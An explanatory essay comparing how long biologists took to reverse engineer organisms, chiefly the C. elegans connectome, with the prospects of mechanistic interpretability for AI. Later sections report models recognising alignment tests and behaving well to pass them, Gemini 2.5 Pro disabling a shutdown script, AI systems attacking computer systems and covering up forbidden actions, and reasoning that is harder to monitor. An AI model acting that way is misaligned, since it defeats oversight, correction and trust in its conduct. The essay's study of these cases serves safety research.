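# How long reverse engineering took in biology, and what that implies for understanding neural networks

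## Reverse engineering in biology and in AI: what is being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations of its internal parts. Its practitioners often call this reverse engineering, which means working out how an existing system functions by examining and testing it, without design documents. Biologists have been doing this to living things for far longer. In some cases they mapped all the parts decades ago and still cannot fully explain what the parts do together. People have therefore used biology's record to estimate how long it will take to understand AI systems.

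Living things and neural networks are similar enough that AI researchers draw on the comparison themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out that evolution and neural network training are both fairly simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms. It is harder to say whether reverse engineering takes a similar amount of time in both fields, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly one compares.

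### Weights and activations

A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, also called neurons because they loosely imitate nerve cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ produces

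$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $w$'s are the weights. Training sets them, rather than a person writing them by hand, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The output $a$ is the unit's activation, which changes with the input. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to give better outputs on a large set of examples. For a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, the examples are mostly text and the output is a prediction of the next word or piece of a word.

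Anyone who has a network's weights can compute everything it does. In a tiny network, that is also enough to explain it. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of 1, adds a constant of −1.5, and switches on only if the total is positive. It therefore switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a constant of −0.5, it would compute "or". A reader can see this because the inputs have known meanings and there are only four cases to try. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has about eight billion weights. Most of its units take their inputs from other units whose meaning nobody has written down, and there are far too many possible texts to try.

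Elhage and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared reverse engineering a neural network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A computer can run the compiled file as it is, but a programmer who wants to know why the program rejects certain inputs first has to recover the variables and functions that the file no longer labels.

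Knowing what a network was trained to do is also not enough to tell us how it does it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of image networks trained to recognize objects, which relied heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence during training.

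A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally. The researchers found features for Dallas, for Texas and for the idea of a capital, and others that make the network more likely to output the name of a capital, or "Austin" specifically. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. In this circuit, the Dallas features raise the activation of the Texas features, and the Texas and "capital" features together raise the activation of the features that produce "Austin".

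To test this hypothesis, the researchers used interventions, changing one part of the system and watching the effect. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that call for a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and put those into the original run in place of the Texas features. The output became "Sacramento". A purely memorized answer would not have changed in this way, although the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

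Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B's own neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their tracing method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the six groups that the earlier work had found. Turning a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

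The bluntest intervention is ablation, which switches a part off, either by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs. Researchers also use it to grade a proposed circuit. Let $m$ be some measure of the behavior, say how much more strongly the model favors "are" over "is" after the words "The parents". Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{all but the circuit ablated}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{nothing ablated}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

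A score of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the whole behavior. A second score, completeness, uses the same ratio but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. It should be 0, since otherwise something outside the circuit contributes to the behavior. On simple tests of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues came close to both targets with about 200 neurons.

Dallas is a favorable case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the circuit in a substitute network, an imperfect imitation of the original built from more readable parts, before testing it on the original. They wanted a substitute because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous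 example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, which Cammarata now disputes, is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

### The biological counterparts

Neuroscientists have their own versions of most of these. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Recording means measuring the activity of neurons while an animal does something. A lesion is damage to a chosen part of the nervous system, and newer methods can silence neurons temporarily, for example with light.

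| In biology | In a neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | Unit | A nerve cell has a rich internal chemistry; a unit is one line of arithmetic |
| Connectome | Architecture and weights | A wiring map alone does not give the strength and sign of every connection; the weights do |
| Recording | Reading activations | Recordings usually cover a sample of cells, with noise; activations are complete and exact |
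| Lesion or silencing | Ablation | A lesion can affect tissue around its target; ablation changes only the chosen units directly |
| Decoding a stimulus from brain activity | Training a "probe" to read information from activations | Close match, with a shared trap: information can be present without the system using it |
| Genome | No clean counterpart | See below |

The logic of the experiments carries over well. Neuroscientists particularly trust double dissociations, in which damage to region A impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to region B does the reverse. The Dallas experiment found a similar pattern. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and suppressing the "capital" features did the opposite.

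The genome is hard to match to any one part of a neural network. It is an organism's complete DNA, including the genes that specify its proteins. Like a network's weights, it is a complete record that can be copied exactly. But trained weights are ready to run, whereas a genome does nothing until a cell reads it, and it produces a brain only through development. One could instead compare the genome to the code that sets up and trains a network, since both come before the finished system, but much of what a trained network can do comes from its data. Comparisons between genomics and interpretability therefore work better for the general situation, a complete list of parts with unknown functions, than for any particular part.

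He and colleagues mention neuromodulators, chemicals that can make the same biological circuit perform different functions and that have no equivalent in an ordinary neural network. Researchers now routinely replace a network's internal state for one input with its state for another, as in the swap of Texas for California, but He and colleagues note that this experiment is often technically infeasible in animals.

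### Four goals under one name

"Understanding" a system can mean at least four things, and success at one of them may say little about the others.

Understanding a system can mean predicting what it will do with a given input. Such predictions can succeed for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict symptom relief. But if the patient takes a painkiller, the headaches go away while the Parkinson's symptoms stay relieved, so the prediction fails.

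Reverse engineering can also mean simulation, which is reproducing a system's behavior step by step in a working copy. This would be a great achievement for an animal's nervous system, but it takes almost no effort for a neural network. Anyone who copies the weights and runs them has a perfect simulation, but understands the network no better than before. The years biologists have spent trying to simulate organisms therefore have no direct counterpart in interpretability.

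Mechanistic interpretability has traditionally aimed to explain neural networks by their parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) says such a theory should explain the activity of neurons, and how that activity relates to behavior, in concepts people can understand. Ba adds that neuroscience still lacks such a theory for intelligent behavior, despite a decade of major advances in recording neural activity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break the work into three steps: dividing the network into components, proposing what each one does, and testing whether the proposals hold.

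People can choose the level at which such an explanation stops. He and colleagues illustrate this with the neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register. One can say that the machine adds, or that it adds decimal digits from the right and carries, or one can describe the gears or transistors that do the carrying. Someone may have a complete explanation at one level without having any at another.

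The remaining goal is control, which means being able to change the system and to rule behaviors out. Changing the system is the easier part. He and colleagues suggest that the best measure of understanding in an engineering field may be whether people can fix the systems they have or train better ones. Even so, changes can have surprising results, because a network sometimes compensates for a part that researchers have disabled. Ruling a behavior out is harder. The Sacramento experiment shows that researchers can alter one answer to one question, but to show that a model will never deceive its users, they would need a claim that covers every input, including those nobody has thought of.

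The Transmitter cites results showing that fully understanding a circuit can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 23 hand-picked neurons in Llama's Texas circuit have about 8.4 million on-and-off combinations, and all 257 have more than $10^{77}$. Real circuits may require far fewer interventions than the worst case. But Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and he sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

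### Timescales and reference classes

A statement such as "it took biologists seventy years" is meaningless without a stated goal, starting date and end point. For example, Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins, a family of signaling molecules. That explanation took 72 years if we count from the first sale, but 36 if we count from 1935, when Ulf von Euler named prostaglandins. A doctor who only wanted to bring down a fever did not need the explanation. Similarly, biologists published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, which marks the end of the work if the goal is to map the worm's nervous system, but the start if the goal is to explain how that nervous system works.

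Targets in AI need the same care. *Anthropic CEO*, an article from AiNews, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of having tools by 2027 that can reliably detect most model problems. This goal has a date and a rough criterion for success, though "most" is open to interpretation, and meeting it would require much less than a full explanation.

Two leading teams have since changed their goals. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Even if a forecast of forty years for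 full explanation is correct, these teams could learn very little from it about their present projects.

Forecasts based on history usually start with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The forecaster starts from how long those cases took, then considers what is special about the new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how his team, which was writing a school curriculum, expected to finish in about two years. One member, asked about comparable teams, recalled that around 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. This method tends to correct the optimism of people close to a project, but they still have to decide which cases are comparable, and the result is misleading if they leave out the unfinished ones.

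How long it takes to understand AI systems matters because the systems keep changing. Amodei argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but people can still influence the order in which things get built. He describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", as quoted in the podcast episode *The Urgency of Interpretability by Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Lindsey's update gives a more specific reason to hurry. Developers now catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If tools that read the internal computation are five years away, developers could conceivably hold back some uses of AI until the tools are ready, but if they are fifty years away, almost every decision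 about powerful AI will have to rest on other safeguards.

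## Three views of what biology's record implies for AI

Writers on the future of interpretability fall roughly into three camps. Some think full understanding is a very long way off, because complex systems are hard to explain by their parts even when researchers have a complete map. Others expect much faster progress, because biologists struggled for decades to get data that AI researchers already have. A third group thinks the date of full understanding matters little, since partial understanding is useful long before then. Few writers in any camp derive a number of years directly from biology's record. Amodei gives a range of years, but the pessimists give no figure, and "decades" is inferred from their arguments.

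### Complex systems and their parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the field's lack of results on researchers treating a neural network like a clock, which a person can take apart and understand piece by piece. They think a network is more like the weather, because both consist of huge numbers of components with countless weak connections and have emergent properties, which appear only when enough components act together. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up what each neuron contributed.

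They also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture fully. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation they can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. A kilobyte of text, or about a paragraph, is a billion times shorter than a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in a 2018 interview that they quote. He said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit the rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

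The argument from length works best against the possibility of an explanation that one person could hold in mind all at once. Engineers can maintain programs with millions of lines because they can look up the part they need and mostly ignore the rest. An explanation of a neural network could be just as long and still be useful if people could read its parts separately. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far trained networks can be divided into parts that people can understand separately.

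*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related argument from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. The post suggests that an advanced AI acting in the world may well be such a system. If so, even perfect knowledge of its internals would not let researchers predict its behavior faster than running it, although a rougher model might still predict some things reliably. Because this limit applies to prediction, researchers could still explain afterward how a network arrived at a particular answer.

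Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite interpretability's own history. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could hardly have reflected what the network had learned. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished with a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that carried out one task. The parts they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

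That verdict seems too harsh. Saliency maps are meant to identify which inputs matter, not what the network does with them, so we can learn little about circuits from their failure. The list also leaves out the Dallas circuit, which Lindsey and colleagues had published about two months earlier. But the Chinchilla result is a fair warning, since months of work produced only a partial explanation of one task.

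Hendrycks and Hiscott do not estimate how many years mechanistic interpretability will take. They advise people planning for AI safety to assume that it will not work out at all. An estimate of "decades" requires a further argument that they do not make: organisms are complex systems too, and biologists have had complete maps of some of them for decades without being able to explain them, so AI researchers should expect something similar. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They say this approach has already helped to make models more honest and to remove potentially dangerous knowledge.

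Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, seems to be more broadly pessimistic. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post counts him among those who no longer find fundamental progress towards understanding intelligence plausible, but disagrees with them.

### Obstacles of access

Chris Olah, who began one of the first systematic attempts to understand every part of a neural network, is more hopeful. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah writes that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can record every neuron, read every weight and repeat an experiment on exactly the same network. Neuroscientists have "only started to understand the human brain after decades of research", so Olah thinks AI researchers who want to move quickly should probably exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

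That is a claim about what rapid progress would require, and Olah did not predict that such progress would happen. The claim becomes a forecast only if we add that poor access was the main reason biologists were slow, and that assumption is again a reconstruction. Suppose biologists took 40 years to explain some circuit. If they spent 35 of those years building instruments and collecting data, researchers who start with all the data might need only five. But having the data from the start would save only a quarter of the time if biologists spent ten years collecting it and 30 years working out what it meant.

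In April 2025, Amodei wrote that if interpretability stayed on its current trajectory, he "would bet strongly" on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI "within 5-10 years", or between 2030 and 2035. He compares the method to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for many kinds of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, treat them with further training, and scan the model again.

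Amodei bases this forecast mainly on recent progress in AI. A year before he wrote, researchers could not identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace the steps of its thinking, but by the time he wrote they could do both. He mentions biology only briefly, when he invites neuroscientists to join the field because data on artificial networks are much easier to collect. He also acknowledges that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would put the share it had found at around 3 percent or less. Researchers had also traced only a small number of circuits by hand, out of what Amodei expected to be millions. But just as a doctor can find a tumor without explaining the whole body, a good diagnostic tool may work without a full list of features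 and circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, partly responding to Amodei, point out that a real MRI scan shows blood flow and the brain areas associated with certain ideas, but cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They agree that an "MRI for AI" would be useful, but they expect it to come from their top-down approach. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether people can build it out of features and circuits.

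Twenty months later, it is still unclear whether Amodei will win the bet. The tools are not yet good enough. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Anthropic's latest plans, reports that the company does not consider methods that read a model's activations reliable enough to be its main defense. These methods can already help find problems that other monitoring might miss.

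Amodei has become more worried about time. In 2025 he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date in his forecast for interpretability. He also doubted that companies could slow down to address the risks, even within democratic countries. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) describes a "real reversal" in Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason Amodei gives is that AI systems across the industry are now getting better at building their successors. Two extra years would help, but would move his earliest dates for powerful AI only to 2028 or 2029.

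Researchers could read every weight and activation in neural networks from the start, but by Hendrycks and Hiscott's account they had little to show for more than a decade of interpretability work. Poor access therefore cannot explain the slow progress. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread some early evidence, come to believe that networks were "tangled knots", and so spent years studying approximate, untangled copies instead of the networks themselves. Cammarata now thinks the outlook may be "far better than I'd feared", and that researchers can do "rapid normal science" directly on neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale.

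Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and gives no date. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) have since added evidence that individual neurons are readable, though Cammarata co-wrote the first. Other researchers doubt that this brings full understanding much closer. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since someone may know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce a decision.

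### Useful before it is complete

Nanda has largely given up on full understanding but remains hopeful about interpretability. In the 2025 interview *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, the interviewer, Wiblin, sums up Nanda's position as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda also says that researchers have "already achieved things that I think are genuinely useful for safety".

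His team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of bad behavior had fallen to zero. But the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector, a pattern of activations that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a tendency in a model. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

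Smith and colleagues emphasize that the researchers could repair a broken safety test while understanding very little about how the model worked inside. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin before Vane discovered how it worked. But the 8 percent figure is approximate. The vector removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if subtracting the vector had side effects that caused some of the bad behavior.

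Researchers sometimes do not need to look inside the model. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind's team said it changed strategy in December 2025 partly because it was "disappointed by the amount of progress" that it and others had made on ambitious reverse engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. Researchers judged these networks largely by how closely they reproduced the original activations, but nobody knew how close the match needed to be. Practical tests were more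 informative. For example, the team predicted that a detector built on these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The features were good for revealing things that nobody had thought to look for. One commenter on the team's post, a longtime skeptic of the field, called the change of strategy "entirely foreseeable".

The team had other reasons too. Recent models do things worth investigating that earlier models hardly did, such as recognizing when they are being tested. Ball reports that Amodei has a similar complaint about the models of 2023, comparing the study of their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Most existing methods also struggle with models that use tools and reason at length. Finally, the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match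 people at most tasks within two to five years. Smith and colleagues say the strongest argument for their new approach is that it seems to be having an impact. They cannot rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with enough time and investment, and they call it "one bet among several".

Lindsey, at Anthropic, first points to new demand for interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things. Developers also want to catch bad behavior as it happens and anticipate how training will affect it. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for these purposes. In addition to Anthropic's finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor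 than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sina adds that researchers had gradually come to see fully reverse engineering a large network as extremely difficult, but does not attribute this view to Lindsey. Anthropic's team also still does basic research on how models think and generalize. So its change of priorities is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's that full reverse engineering is slow.

Some critics worry that a search for useful tools will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. The projects with the best scores then survive, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Another commenter on Smith and colleagues' post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within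 ten years. Smith and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how much of this work the field needs. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because it is what most of them enjoy.

How much to rely on partial understanding also depends on what other safeguards exist. A tool that catches half of a model's lies is valuable alongside several other checks, but would provide little assurance on its own.

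### Where the views part

These views are more compatible than they sound. Full explanation could take decades, while good diagnostic tools arrive within ten years and cruder ones help today. But people's expectations also depend on their answers to several factual questions:

- Once researchers have a complete wiring diagram or list of parts, how much work is left? If most of it is left, having a network's weights saves less time than Olah's comparison suggests.
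- How long did biologists take to explain a single, well-defined computation, and why did they solve a few other problems much faster?
- Would biologists' standard methods have worked if their data had been perfect? If not, AI researchers who borrow those methods could fail as well, however much they record.
- Are trained networks as tangled as living things? Cammarata has looked at open models with up to trillions of weights, but as testingthewaters notes, nobody knows whether the same techniques apply to companies' models with secret designs.
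- Do explanations carry over from one network to the next? If researchers have to start again with every new model, they may never catch up.
- Are neural networks harder to study than organisms in some ways, and do those difficulties cancel out the advantages of access?
- How many more experiments can AI researchers run than biologists could, and how much time do additional experiments and researchers actually save?
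- How much understanding does a particular safety measure need? Repairing the tests of Sonnet 4.5 took very little, whereas showing that a model will never deceive anyone might require a nearly complete explanation.

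## Whether a complete wiring diagram explains behavior: the worm C. elegans since 1986

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimeter long. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still cannot fully explain how those neurons produce the worm's behavior. Modern AI systems are far larger, but this precedent is less discouraging for interpretability than it seems, because the map left out much of what a neural network's weights contain. Biologists have spent much of the time since trying to measure what was missing.

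### Making the map by hand

In June 1963, the biologist Sydney Brenner wrote to the head of his laboratory in Cambridge, England, that he would like "to tame a small metazoan organism", meaning a multicellular animal (quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*). Brenner had helped to discover how genes carry information, and he now wanted to use genetics to study the nervous system. According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, he needed an animal that was easy to breed, did interesting things, and was small enough to map under an electron microscope. Mapping required an electron microscope because synapses, the contacts between neurons, are too small to see with ordinary light. The fruit fly, with around 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. *C. elegans* had about 300 neurons and the same cells in every individual, and its life cycle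 took three and a half days.

Brenner planned to breed mutants that behaved abnormally and see what had changed in their nervous systems. For that he needed a map of a normal worm's nervous system. Nichol Thomson, a microscopist, cut worms into extremely thin slices and photographed them. John White joined in 1969 to build a computer system that could trace each neuron from slice to slice, but the computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, and White and the technician Eileen Southgate ended up doing the tracing by hand. They numbered each neuron in print after print, and whenever two numbers turned out to belong to the same cell, they erased one and redid that stretch. They worked through more than 8,000 slices. No single series of slices covered the whole animal, so they combined series from several worms into one diagram.

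The wiring diagram took 15 years to make. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, which connect two cells electrically. It also had 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. When biologists later made the neurons of living worms glow, they found only one tracing error. However, the diagram was not quite complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others.

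Better computers have since made mapping much faster. Brenner's group started mapping the wiring of the male worm's tail in the 1970s, and Emmons and colleagues later finished it. Once they had the software, the work took two years.

### Circuits that the map explained

The map was useful even before it was published. The motor neurons in the nerve cord fell into groups whose shapes suggested their functions. One group seemed to drive forward crawling and another backward crawling, with "command" neurons controlling which group was active. White, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie tested this by killing the various types of cell with a laser, and the worms moved as predicted.

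Chalfie and colleagues explained the worm's response to touch in the same way in 1985. A worm backs away when stroked gently on the head and crawls forward when stroked on the tail. The researchers had noticed that a set of neurons just under the skin had unusually large internal fibers, and suspected that these cells sensed touch. When they killed the cells, the worm no longer reacted to a stroke from an eyebrow hair. The wiring explained the direction of movement, because the touch cells in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backward and those in the tail to the circuit for crawling forward.

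*Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* reports that three of these six touch neurons trigger the backward escape and two trigger the forward escape. The sixth responds to touch near the tail, but it is not needed for an escape and cannot trigger one by itself. Someone who had only recorded its activity might well have included it in the circuit.

Researchers could work out how the touch circuit works because few steps separate the skin from the muscles, the behavior is easy to see, and they could test each cell by removing it. Most of the worm's behavior is harder to explain. Worms search for food, remember where they last found it, avoid poisons and look for mates, and they have to decide which to do first. Even a worm following a smell turns at moments that seem random, so biologists can predict how often it will turn but not exactly when.

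The circuits for most of these behaviors lie in the nerve ring, a dense bundle around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain, but White and his colleagues could see no clear circuits there. Information generally flows from sensory neurons towards muscles, but the neurons in between are so heavily interconnected that a signal could get from almost any cell to almost any other in a few steps, so we learn very little from finding a path between two neurons. For example, Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that thirteen little-studied types of neuron connect directly, through chemical synapses, to 59 percent of all the neurons in the worm, and reach 98 percent in two steps.

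Emmons counts 46 types of interneuron, neurons that are neither mainly sensory nor mainly motor. In December 2024, the functions of 26 of these types were still largely unknown. He uses improved wiring diagrams to suggest functions for most of the 26, but other researchers will have to test his suggestions by experiment.

### What the map leaves out

The worm's map shows which connections exist, and the number and size of the synapses roughly indicate their strength. But electron micrographs do not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. If this is unknown for ten connections in a circuit, there are 1,024 possible combinations of excitation and inhibition.

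Biologists can sometimes guess a connection's sign from the genes a cell uses, but the guess can be wrong. A temperature-sensing neuron called AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbor AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals between cells. The map also lacks the timing of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that without such information nobody could get from the wiring diagram to "the dynamics of even two neurons".

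Neuropeptides are a further problem, because they can drift through the body and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Researchers published a map of this "wireless" signaling in 2023. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that the worm's neurons have, on average, more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones.

No single wiring diagram fits every worm, either. In 2021, Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical worms. According to OpenWorm's *Witvliet et al. 2021*, six were larvae of various ages and two were adults. The overall shape of the brain stayed the same from birth, but the worms gained and strengthened synapses as they grew, and each brain was partly unique.

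Even in one worm, a neuron's role can change from moment to moment. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded neurons across the brain as worms behaved, and modeled how each neuron's activity related to the behavior. They found that some neurons changed what they encoded depending on the worm's state.

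### Measuring how signals travel

Researchers might have filled many of these gaps decades ago if they had been able to record from the worm's neurons. In larger animals, they do this by inserting fine electrodes, but the worm's neurons are so small that this became possible only later and is still difficult. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that researchers have to hold the worm still and cut open its outer layer, and can then record only one or a few cells at a time.

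Researchers solved this by breeding worms whose neurons glow more brightly when calcium levels rise, as they do when a neuron is active. But the glowing cells looked alike, so researchers often could not tell which neuron they were recording. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini published a color code that identifies each neuron. This let them compare whole-brain recordings with the connectome, and they found no correlation between the two. Yemini told The Transmitter that some colleagues could not believe it, while others saw a natural difference between hardware and software. An independent team got the same result the next year.

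Two neurons can be active together without either affecting the other, so recording spontaneous activity is a weak test of what the connections do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead bred worms whose neurons could be switched on with light, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and watched how the others responded. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

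Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. This is a lower limit, because many other pairs had responses too variable to classify. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Some neurons also responded strongly to cells that, based on the wiring, should have had almost no effect on them.

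The researchers then simulated the same experiment. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated its sign from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. They compared the predicted responses $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured responses $y_i$ using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions would score 1. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than someone who simply guessed the average for every pair. When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their data, without adding new connections, the match improved but was still poor.

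Part of the difference came from wireless signaling. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that could hardly release neuropeptides, and the mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The researchers identified 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs probably communicate only by wireless signals. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, though many biologists had thought neuropeptides were slow.

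The atlas has limits too. The worms could not crawl during the experiment, and the genes that made the experiment possible also slowed them. When free to move, they crawled at least five times more slowly than ordinary worms. The researchers activated only one neuron at a time, so they could not see how a neuron combines several inputs.

### What the wiring can predict

In November 2024, members of the same laboratory posted a more encouraging result. Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the atlas data and tested it on worms they had left out. In simplified form, the model is

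$$x_{t+1} = Wx_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

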